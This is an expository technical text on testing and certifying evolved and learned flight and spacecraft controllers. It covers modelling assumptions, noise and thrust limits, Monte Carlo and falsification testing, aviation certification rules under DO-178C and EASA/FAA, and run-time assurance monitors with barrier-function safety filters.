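A proof applies to the equations the engineer gave the checker, and the real closed loop never matches them exactly. The plant's mass is slightly different, the actuators reach their limits and the sensors are noisy. After a proof succeeds, the engineer still has to test each assumption behind it.

| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The plant's equations and parameters are right | Repeat the proof on a more detailed model; find the smallest parameter change that breaks a requirement |
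| Readings and commands happen at the modelled instants, without extra delay | Put the real sampling and delay into the model and repeat the proof |
| The actuator delivers what the controller commands | Add the limits to the proof |
| The measurements are exact | Add a bounded error and find the largest one the proof allows |
| The computer calculates with exact numbers | Add a bound on rounding; check the program or weights that the machine will run |
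| The plant starts inside the certified set | Compare the set with the states in which operators will switch the controller on |

The first two matter most for a controller found by search, because the search picked it for its score on the same model that the proof uses. If the model contains an error, some candidates score higher because of it, and the search is more likely to pick them. An engineer who derives a law by hand from the same model inherits the error too, but doesn't try thousands of laws and keep the one that scores best. Training a network in a simulator carries the same risk. In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a simulation study of quadrotors, adding motor delay and actuator limits to the training simulator improved the learned controllers' expected transfer to real aircraft. These additions did not have the same effect on conventional controllers, whose formulas rest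 on a simpler model.

### Commands held between samples

Jain and colleagues proved their docking and pursuit designs on a model that advances in one-second steps by the Euler method. In each step the position changes by the current velocity, and the velocity changes by the thrust. A real thruster holds its command for the whole second, so the thrust also moves the spacecraft during the step, by half a metre for an acceleration of 1 m/s². The zero-order-hold model includes this movement.

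For the sliding mass, the two models are

$$\text{Euler:}\quad x_1^+ = x_1 + x_2,\quad x_2^+ = x_2 + u; \qquad \text{held:}\quad x_1^+ = x_1 + x_2 + \tfrac12 u,\quad x_2^+ = x_2 + u.$$

In the Euler model, the law $u = -x_1 - 2x_2$ brings the mass to rest at its target in two steps from any start, and no law can do it in fewer steps from every start. A search for the fewest steps would therefore settle on this law. With held commands, the same law never brings the mass to rest. After a start at rest 1 m away, the velocity ends up alternating between about +0.67 and −0.67 m/s. The mass swings 17 cm to either side between samples, but its position at the sampling instants approaches zero, so a log of sampled positions would look like a successful arrival. The change of model affects the gentler law from the previous section, $u = -0.15x_1 - 0.8x_2$, very little. The slowest part of its error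 shrinks to 77% of its previous size in each step instead of 70%.

Jain and colleagues re-checked 24 finished designs, 12 for docking and 12 for pursuit, on the zero-order-hold model, keeping each design's gains and certificate. All 24 certificates were still valid. Eight of the docking designs needed at most three more steps than before, and the other four needed fewer.

The pursuit guarantees changed much more. The certified radius grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs with the smallest radii under the Euler model, and by factors of 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. The first group included the best designs from Astra, Sol, Opus and the classical certificate optimiser. Part of the growth arose because the search had shaped the certificates for the Euler model, but the pursuit itself also got worse. In simulations against an evading target, the first group ended at distances between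 0.029 and 0.043, farther away than the second group, which stayed below 0.024. Jain and colleagues call these simulations exploratory because they hadn't planned them in advance.

Astra's 0.2% lead over the optimiser therefore means nothing in practice, since a routine correction to the model can triple the radii.

The re-check covers only the sampling instants. It does not establish what happens between them or how far from the target the linear model of orbital motion stays accurate.

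### Thrust limits, noise and rounding

The docking proofs also assumed unlimited thrust. Jain and colleagues repeated them with a limit of 0.2 m/s² on each thruster axis. They treated the part of the command that the thruster can't deliver as an unknown quantity that obeys a sector inequality, as was done earlier for the neurons of a network. Eleven of the 12 docking designs passed with their original gains and certificate matrices, and their guaranteed settling times were 1.0 to 2.2 times as long as before. Jain and colleagues found no proof with this method for the twelfth, which came from the classical optimiser.

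Simulating the expected mission can leave this assumption untested. For a hand-designed law, simulated flights from the mission's starting states never reached the thrust limit in 1,200 steps. Yet the proof also covers a state that the flights did not, at the target position with a speed of 0.75 m/s, where the law commands 0.23 m/s². For eight of the docking designs, Jain and colleagues found a state inside the certified region where the command reaches the limit. They found none for the rest, so those proofs may not involve the limit.

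The docking designs have not been proved to obey the speed limit when thrust is limited. The pursuit designs, whose guarantees set no limit on thrust, command accelerations far above 0.2 m/s² in simulation.

To cover sensor noise, the proof has to hold for the law $u = K(z + n)$, where $n$ is any measurement error up to a stated size. The largest error for which the docking guarantees held was between 0.0005 and 0.001, in units that combine metres and metres per second, or 2.5 to 4.8% of the docking tolerance. If all the error were in position, the sensors would have to be accurate to between half a millimetre and one millimetre to guarantee arrival within 2 cm. At half the permitted error, the guaranteed docking times were 1.05 to 2.1 times as long as without noise. The control loop may tolerate more noise than the proof covers, but an engineer who relies on the proof needs sensors that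 meet its limit. No proof yet covers noise and limited thrust together.

Rounding mattered least. Calculating the command in single precision (about seven significant digits) reduced the permitted measurement error by at most 0.4%, and double precision made no visible difference. This estimate assumes a standard bound on floating-point errors without proving that it holds for a particular flight computer.

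Engineers often convert a neural network's weights to 8-bit integers so that it runs on a small processor. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding can change each one by up to about 0.004. The weighted sum in a neuron with 64 inputs between −1 and 1 could then shift by up to about 0.25, and the shift carries into the next layer. A certificate for the original weights does not cover the converted ones, so the verifier has to run on the converted network.

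### What the network receives

A network's output is unpredictable for inputs far from its training data, and a proof over a box of inputs does not apply outside the box. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that steers an interceptor aircraft. One of its inputs was originally the time since the engagement began. In flight tests, the policy ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded every value in the training data, and the policy behaved unpredictably. The input had also added nothing to its decisions. A range check on every input would have caught this fault before the flight tests. If the controller had been an explicit formula, a reviewer could have seen the time in it and asked what happens when it gets large.

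Many policies also act on estimates from a second network. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. From camera images, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $\hat p$, and its heading error, $\hat\theta$. The turn rate is then

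$$u = \tan(-0.013\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta).$$

If the heading estimate has a constant error of one degree, the aircraft settles on a path $0.44/0.013 \times 0.0175 = 0.59$ m to one side.

Lin and colleagues measured the estimation errors on a set of test images and chose limits that contain a given fraction of them. They then used reachability analysis to check whether any sequence of errors within those limits could push the aircraft off the runway in 20 seconds. When the aircraft starts on the centreline, the controller is provably safe for limits that contain up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% it is not provably safe with the same two gains, but it is with other values of them.

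About one test image in 300 had an error that the guarantee doesn't cover. The images came from a flight simulator, and a real runway in rain could produce larger errors more often. But the proof allows the errors to take their most harmful value at every instant, so a single large error wouldn't necessarily cause an excursion.

### Random tests and what they can claim

When a model is too detailed for a proof, engineers usually turn to Monte Carlo testing, which simulates the loop many times with randomly drawn conditions. These can include the conditions varied for training in the flight simulator of *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which were noise on every sensor, a steady wind of 3 to 5 m/s from any direction, gusts, a delay of up to one simulation step and errors in the aerodynamic coefficients.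 Tests that draw from the same ranges as the training can't reveal an effect that both leave out.

Suppose the loop fails in a fraction $p$ of all runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After $n$ runs without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 300 runs this is 1%, and a claim of one in a million takes three million runs. Ten perfect landings, the number Guo and colleagues used to score each lander program, would show only that the failure rate is below 26%.

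The claim is valid only if the engineer finalized the controller before the runs. Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates on 100 runs each, and every candidate fails 5% of the time. About six will pass all 100 runs by luck, and the formula would wrongly put their failure rate below 3%. The winner therefore needs a fresh set of runs, and so does any version repaired after a failure.

Random sampling may also rarely produce the worst case. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover that navigates in the dark with a position error that grows by up to 0.1 m per second. They ran 10,000 random simulations from each starting state, and the results had settled after the first 1,000. The simulations still missed collisions that the reachability analysis found from many starting states, because random errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for a whole run.

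### Searching for the worst case

Falsification replaces the random draw with an optimiser that searches for a failure. The evolved law $u = -x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2x_2$ for the sliding mass, in its original continuous-time model, fails if the mass starts at rest more than about 2.009 from its target. If the requirements permit starts up to 2.02, only about one start in 190 fails, and 100 random runs would more likely than not miss all the failing starts. A falsifier could look for the start that leaves the mass furthest from its target after ten seconds. This distance tends to grow as the start moves outwards, so the search moves towards the edge of the permitted range and soon finds a failure.

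Each run of a falsifier depends on the previous ones, so the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply. The optimiser can also stop at a local worst case. If the falsifier finds no failure, the engineer has better evidence than from the same number of random runs, but no bound on the probability of failure.

The parametric safety margin applies this kind of search to the plant's parameters. In *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy surround the nominal parameters with a box whose sides reflect how uncertain each parameter is. They enlarge the box, keeping its proportions, until it touches parameter values that violate a requirement. The margin is the size of the box at that point. The optimiser also returns these critical values, so the engineer knows which parameters to measure more accurately. The method needs only a simulation, so the plant can be nonlinear and the controller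 can be of any kind.

One study tested eleven controllers that several researchers had designed for a benchmark problem from 1990, in which a force on one mass has to control a second mass attached by a spring. Six parameters could vary, including both masses, the spring's stiffness and the loop gain. The controllers had to be stable, settle within 15 seconds of a blow and keep the command within its limits. Only three met all the requirements even with the nominal parameters. The best had a margin of 0.038, which, for the chosen box of parameter variations, allows each mass and the spring's stiffness to change by about 2% and the loop gain by about 1% at the same time. For stability alone, the same controller tolerates changes of about 21% in the masses, 27% in the spring's stiffness and 11% in the gain. The settling requirement, which stability margins don't measure, was the weak point.

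The gain and phase margins were also a poor guide to stability under changed parameters. A controller with margins of 15.1 dB and 57° stayed stable for changes of up to 28% in the masses, while one with margins of only 6.0 dB and 34° stayed stable for changes of up to 37%. These margins are calculated for the nominal plant, and a change in mass alters the loop differently from a change in gain.

Because the problem is not convex, the optimiser can miss the nearest failure and overestimate the margin. Crespo and colleagues suggest testing random points inside the box and restarting the search from any that fail. The box also makes Monte Carlo testing faster, because random draws inside it need no simulation. If 99% of draws fall inside the box, simulating 1,000 draws from outside it is equivalent to running about 100,000 ordinary simulations.

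Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, make the same calculation for the controller's gains. They look for the largest box of gains that meets every requirement for all plants in a given range. They use this box to guide tuning, but it also shows how accurately the flight computer has to store the gains.

### When the machine behaves differently

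Testing on the real machine is the only check on effects that nobody thought to model. Gongora, Passow and Hopgood (2009), in *Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems*, used no simulator even during the search. They evolved PID gains for the heading and altitude of a 210-gram indoor helicopter by trying every candidate on the helicopter, 600 in a typical run.

The same controller gains scored differently on each flight, so the best candidate of one generation could do worse in the next. Gongora and colleagues retested the leading candidates several times and chose the one with the most consistent results. But to prevent crashes, they had fixed the helicopter to a stand during the altitude runs. Springs balanced the stand's weight but not its inertia, which slowed the climb, so the search produced a large integral gain to compensate. When they released the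 helicopter, its altitude became unstable, and they had to remove the integral term.

Gongora and colleagues conclude that evolution on real hardware always produces robust controllers. Their altitude controller contradicts this, since it was consistent on the stand but unstable off it. The stand was in effect a simulator with the wrong mass, and the search adapted to that error.

Learned controllers still behave differently in recent flight tests than in simulation. *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025) reports a quadrotor policy that hovered and reached its waypoints outdoors but first lost altitude, which it had not done in simulation. Its developers suspect an aggressive policy, different gains in the low-level motor control and a communication delay. They had varied the mass, inertia and gravity in training, but not the gains or the delay.

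In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural controller entirely in simulation, varying the moments of inertia by ±15%, and it then turned a 4.2 kg satellite reliably in repeated manoeuvres in orbit. Shortly before launch, the team had learned that the wheels that turn the satellite give poor speed readings below 350 revolutions per minute, so they added a second network to keep the wheels out of that range. In orbit, the first network performed well enough without it. The tests lasted at most 15 minutes. They measured the attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings, so they show how well the satellite turned relative to its starting attitude, but not whether it pointed in the right direction in space.

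Testing a policy in stages exposes different assumptions at each stage. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The team tested it first in the training simulator, then in NASA's own simulator, which runs the robot's flight software, then with the robot floating on a granite table, and finally on the station. The policy that flew reached its goal in 92% of runs in the training simulator, and in 89% when the robot's mass varied by up to its full nominal value. A policy with a 92% success rate completes three flights in a row 78% of the time, so a few flights can reveal a large modelling error but can't confirm the success rate.

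## Approval by safety authorities and fallback controllers

An aircraft maker needs a safety authority's approval before an aircraft with a new controller can carry passengers. Besides evidence about the control law, the authority wants evidence that the onboard software computes this law and does nothing else. For conventional software, applicants usually provide the software evidence by following the industry standard DO-178C, which both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

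### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C bases the amount of work required on the worst consequence a software failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, and levels B, C and D are for progressively milder effects. Software that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner is normally level A.

The applicant writes requirements for the software and refines them until a programmer can turn them into code. Every requirement must be linked to the code that implements it, and all code to a requirement, which exposes forgotten functions and code that nobody asked for. Engineers then write tests based on the requirements, including tests with invalid inputs, and measure how much of the code the tests ran.

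At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. For the evolved lander's rule "above height 0.6, if the descent is faster than 1.0, fire the main engine", three tests are enough. One has both conditions true, and each of the other two has a different condition false. If no test can reach a line, it is dead code and the applicant has to remove it. This check would have found the "conservative" branch in the best steel-rolling program.

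### Can an evolved formula pass as ordinary software?

Control engineers normally design the control law and give it to programmers as a requirement. Programmers can receive an evolved formula in the same way once it no longer changes, and DO-178C does not forbid a formula for having been found by a computer. The code for $u = -x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2x_2$ traces to the formula, and tests can compare its output with independently computed values.

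Under DO-178C, a requirement that doesn't follow from a higher one is called derived, and the applicant has to give the reason for it and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. The requirement to return to the target explains the spring term $-x_1$ and the damping term $-x_2$. The only reason for $x_1^2x_2$ is that candidates containing it reached the target sooner. A reviewer who asks about that term will find that it also causes the runaway from distant starts. The engineer can then restrict the law to the region where a Lyapunov function proves it safe, or delete the term and accept a slower controller. Deleting each term in turn and repeating the checks is an easy way to find out which ones have a purpose.

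Code coverage does not protect against this fault, because the formula is a single statement with no decisions, and one test covers it completely, even at level A. Coverage measures which code the tests ran, not which plant states they tried. The proofs and margins from the earlier sections must therefore be part of the evidence for the whole system. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, also lets applicants replace some software tests with formal proofs.

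The search program raises the separate question of tool qualification because its output ends up on the aircraft. Under DO-178C, a tool that automates a development step needs qualification if nobody verifies its output. For level A software, a tool that could introduce an error would need almost the same rigour as the software, which is hard to imagine for a language model or a randomised search. The applicant therefore has to verify the formula, whatever produced it. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, applies this principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently, but otherwise it needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

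When an evolved controller comes with a certificate, the need for qualification shifts from the search to the solver that checks the certificate. An applicant who skips tests because the solver has proved the property is relying on the solver, so it must be qualified. The required level is lower than for the search, because a faulty solver can miss an error but can't put one into the flight code.

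### What authorities ask of a trained network

The code that runs a neural network is short, and engineers can easily trace its lines to the instruction to multiply, add and apply the activation function, but the weights determine the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people can't interpret the weights, so engineers can't link them to requirements. They add that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

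In its slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning says that people design conventional software for other people, while a machine's low-level design "is not directly traceable to functional needs". Taken literally, this also applies to an evolved formula. The practical difference is size, since a reviewer can look for a reason behind each term of a three-term formula but not behind each of a network's 10,000 weights. An evolved tree with several hundred branches would be closer to the network in this respect.

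EASA's approach is learning assurance, which shifts part of the scrutiny from the code to the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicant must document data quality and keep the training, validation and test sets separate. The network must meet its performance targets on independent data, with a quantified limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. The applicant must also show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one, a requirement that covers the conversion of weights to 8-bit numbers. Engineers draw the process as a W, which adds a V-shaped sequence for learning to the usual V from requirements down to code and back up through testing.

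These demands are easier to apply to a network that recognises runways than to one that flies the aircraft. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of data to inspect, because the policy generates its own data by acting. Reviewers instead need to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of starting conditions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without collisions.

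A low average error is also less informative about a controller than about a classifier, because one wrong command moves the plant to a state that the training data may have covered poorly, where the next command is more likely to be wrong too.

The FAA puts more weight on the finished network than on how it came about. In meetings with industry, it has listed six characteristics for which applicants will need to define requirements and supply evidence:

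- the precision of the model,
- its behaviour inside and outside its intended domain,
- its expected error,
- the level of confidence in its outputs,
- its sensitivity,
- the completeness of the data.

In this list, sensitivity means how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. It describes the network alone, whereas the sensitivity function describes the closed loop, and the two can change in opposite directions. When the two-neuron policy follows a fast-moving target, its slopes shrink, so it becomes less sensitive by the FAA's definition, but its phase margin almost disappears.

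EASA's 2026 paper, the committee's slides and the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention stability margins or evolved control laws. The nearest terms they use are robustness and generalisation. Existing rules on aircraft stability apply however the control law was designed, so they still cover neural policies, but these documents give applicants no method for showing a neural policy's stability margin.

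EASA's definitions leave the status of control laws found by evolutionary search unclear. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, include "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI, which plainly covers evolutionary search. The resulting law only evaluates a fixed expression in flight, so the better reading is that the search is an AI-based tool and the law is ordinary software. An applicant should settle this with the authority before starting.

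### The rules in autumn 2026

| Document | Status | Learning methods covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses outstanding in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| FAA's case-by-case approvals | In use | Networks that don't change after deployment |
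| SAE/EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for December 2026 | Supervised learning before deployment |

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation in November 2025, as the first step of rulemaking task RMT.0742. The proposal sets general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later, according to its announcement, which Avionics and Testing Innovations reposted as *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the rules for particular fields of aviation.

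EASA first extended its technical guidance to reinforcement learning in its June 2026 concept paper, a consultation document. The paper also covers advanced automation, in which the human supervisor may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) calls the proposed issue a "vector of exploration" in its announcement.

Both authorities exclude networks that keep learning in flight, at least at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that act on their own, even when a person can override them. The date is his reading of EASA's plans and is not set in a rule.

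The FAA has approved a method of compliance for one small neural network. Collins Aerospace used the network to replace a computationally heavy algorithm in a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The company documented the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The case shows that an applicant can get a neural network through the existing process, but the function involves no feedback loop, so the case sets no precedent for showing stability.

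In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on its draft standard and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the publication date as 31 December 2026. The first issue goes only up to level C and covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment. A separate document on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

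A neural policy that flies an airliner by itself, at level A, has no accepted route to approval in 2026. An evolved control law could use the conventional route if the applicant can justify its terms and show that the closed loop is stable.

System architecture can lower the assurance level that the network must meet. ARP4754, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, allows a lower level for one of two independent parts if only errors in both could cause a catastrophe. If one part meets level A, the other can be as low as level C, the highest level that the first issue of ARP6983 will cover. The network could then be the level C part, with a conventional safeguard at level A. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level merely because a network is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to convince the authority that the safeguard is independent.

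### A monitor and a backup controller

Run-time assurance is a safeguard that adds a monitor and a simpler backup controller to a learned policy. The monitor tracks the state of the plant, and engineers verify the backup by conventional methods. The policy stays in control as long as the backup could still recover the plant. When the backup is about to lose that ability, the monitor switches control to it.

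The docking speed limit used earlier shows how to choose the switching condition. The sliding mass is $d$ metres from its target and approaches at $v$ metres per second. Its speed must not exceed $0.2 + 0.5d$, and its thrusters can brake at no more than 0.2 m/s². The backup controller brakes at full thrust until the mass stops.

Switching when the mass reaches the speed limit would be too late. As the mass approaches the target at speed $v$, the limit falls by $0.5v$ every second, so the mass must brake at a rate of at least $0.5v$ to stay under it. At 1 m from the target, the limit is 0.7 m/s and the mass would have to brake at 0.35 m/s², almost twice what the thrusters can deliver.

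The condition has to come from the backup's abilities. Full braking lowers $v^2$ by 0.4 for every metre travelled, so the quantity $v^2 - 0.4d$ stays constant while the backup brakes. If it is zero or negative at the switch, it remains so. The speed limit is then safe as well, because

$$(0.2 + 0.5d)^2 - 0.4d = (0.5d - 0.2)^2 \ge 0,$$

which means that any speed with $v^2 \le 0.4d$ is within the limit. Beyond 0.4 m from the target, where the two curves touch, the backup can keep the mass under the limit from these states and no others. Closer in, the thrusters can hold the limit itself.

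Suppose that the monitor acts once per second and the mass is 4 m away, approaching at 1.0 m/s. If the policy commands no thrust, the mass will be at 3.0 m a second later, still moving at 1.0 m/s. Since $1.0^2$ is less than $0.4 \times 3.0 = 1.2$, the monitor allows the command. If the policy commands full thrust towards the target, the mass will be at 2.9 m and moving at 1.2 m/s. The monitor rejects this command and brakes, because $1.2^2 = 1.44$ exceeds $0.4 \times 2.9 = 1.16$. A simple speed check would allow the command, since the speed limit at 2.9 m is 1.65 m/s. However, even with full braking from that point on, the mass would break the limit 1.46 m from the target and arrive at 0.53 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s.

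The safety proof is by induction and does not depend on the policy. If the current state is recoverable, the monitor either passes a command that leads to another recoverable state or applies the backup, which also keeps the state recoverable. The engineer has to prove that the backup keeps the system within its recoverable set and that the monitor's prediction is accurate to within a known error. The policy can be any size and can be retrained without invalidating the proof.

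The two-neuron policy does not account for the speed limit, and its commands exceed the thrusters' capacity. Without a monitor, a mass starting at rest 4 m from the target, with thrust capped at 0.2 m/s², would break the limit 1.57 m from the target and arrive at nearly 1 m/s. With an ideal, continuously running monitor, the backup takes over 2 m from the target, when the mass is moving at 0.89 m/s, and brings it to rest at the target.

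### How good the backup has to be

A backup with a small certified region interrupts the policy more often. Under the gentle law $u = -0.15x_1 - 0.8x_2$, the quadratic certificate from the earlier section proves safety where $0.04x_1^2 + 0.38x_1x_2 + x_2^2 \le 0.04$. In that set, the law never commands more than 0.16 m/s², so the thrust limit has no effect. The table gives the highest approach speed at which a monitor that checked continuously could still leave the policy in control.

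| Distance | Speed limit | Full braking as backup | Gentle law as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.70 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.20 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.20 m/s | 1.26 m/s | none |

At 2 m, the gentle law's certificate doesn't include a mass at rest, although that state is harmless. The engineer would have to find a larger certificate or use another backup there. Full braking does better in this example only because the plant is simple enough to work out on paper. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup needs a safe condition it can maintain, such as a climb or a steady turn at a safe height.

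The proof also depends on equipment that the policy and the backup share. If a faulty thruster brakes at half strength, a mass approaching at 1.0 m/s needs 5 m to stop, and the monitor would have let it come within 4 m. A speed sensor that reads 0.1 m/s too low can also cause a failure. In the example above, the monitor would predict that coasting leads to 1.0 m/s at 3.0 m, but the mass would actually be moving at 1.1 m/s at 2.9 m, which is too fast to recover. The engineer has to shrink the recoverable set to allow for such errors, just as a proof for the policy itself would have to account for them.

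For a policy that steers by camera, the monitor needs the position and speed from a source other than the policy's network. Otherwise a single misread image could cause errors in both.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it did so as soon as the state became recoverable, the policy could drive the system back to the edge of the recoverable region, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly. Engineers usually require a wider margin for returning control to the policy than for switching to the fallback. They also have to check what inputs the policy receives while it is not in control. In the flight tests of the interceptor aircraft, an elapsed-time input kept growing while the operator had the policy switched off, and the policy then behaved unpredictably.

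### Correcting the command instead of switching

At each moment, a filter picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$. Here $h$ is a control barrier function, which is a barrier function for which some available command always satisfies this inequality. The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the plant may approach the edge of the safe set. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a flight computer can solve quickly.

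For the docking mass, the obvious choice is the distance to the speed limit, $h = 0.2 + 0.5d - v$. It fails for the reason given above. At 1 m and 0.7 m/s, the inequality demands more braking than the thrusters have, so no available command satisfies it. A valid choice beyond 0.4 m is $h = 0.4d - v^2$. If $b$ is the braking rate, then $\dot h = -0.4v + 2vb$, and the inequality becomes

$$b \ge 0.2 - \frac{\alpha h}{2v}.$$

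The thrusters can always satisfy this, because the right-hand side never exceeds 0.2 when $h \ge 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, a mass at 4 m and 1.0 m/s has $h = 0.6$, and the policy may accelerate at up to 0.1 m/s². At 2 m and 0.8 m/s it must brake at 0.1 m/s² or more, and at the edge of the set it must brake fully. The correction grows gradually, without the jump that a switch causes.

The inequality assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the computer holds each command for one second, the mass at 4 m that speeds up at the permitted 0.1 m/s² arrives at 2.95 m with a speed of 1.1 m/s. $v^2$ is then 1.21 but $0.4d$ is only 1.18, so the mass has left the safe set even though the command satisfied the inequality. Even with full braking from then on, it would exceed the speed limit by up to 0.04 m/s on the way in. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter would have required braking at 0.05 m/s² and the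 mass would have stayed inside the set. This checks only one state, so to prove safety, the engineer has to write the condition for the sampled system, so that every permitted command leaves the next state in the set.

Several research groups have used such filters around reinforcement-learning policies for spacecraft docking and inspection. Jain and colleagues contrast this work with their own approach because the learned policy remains in the deployed controller. The safety claim then rests on the filter's proof, and the policy needs no certificate. Verifying a filter is harder for a real spacecraft, with rotation, several thrusters and a moving target, than for the sliding mass, but the difficulty depends on the plant and the barrier function rather than on the number of weights in the policy.

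Neither method shows that the policy accomplishes its task. A mass that stops 3 m from its target and stays there satisfies every condition above. Some policies may also learn to rely on the filter if it is active during training, because they never experience the consequences of a bad command. An engineer should therefore test the policy with the filter on, count how often it intervenes, and repeat the tests in simulation with the filter off. If corrections are frequent, the backup or the filter is controlling the system much of the time, and the engineer must measure performance again for the policy and these safeguards together.
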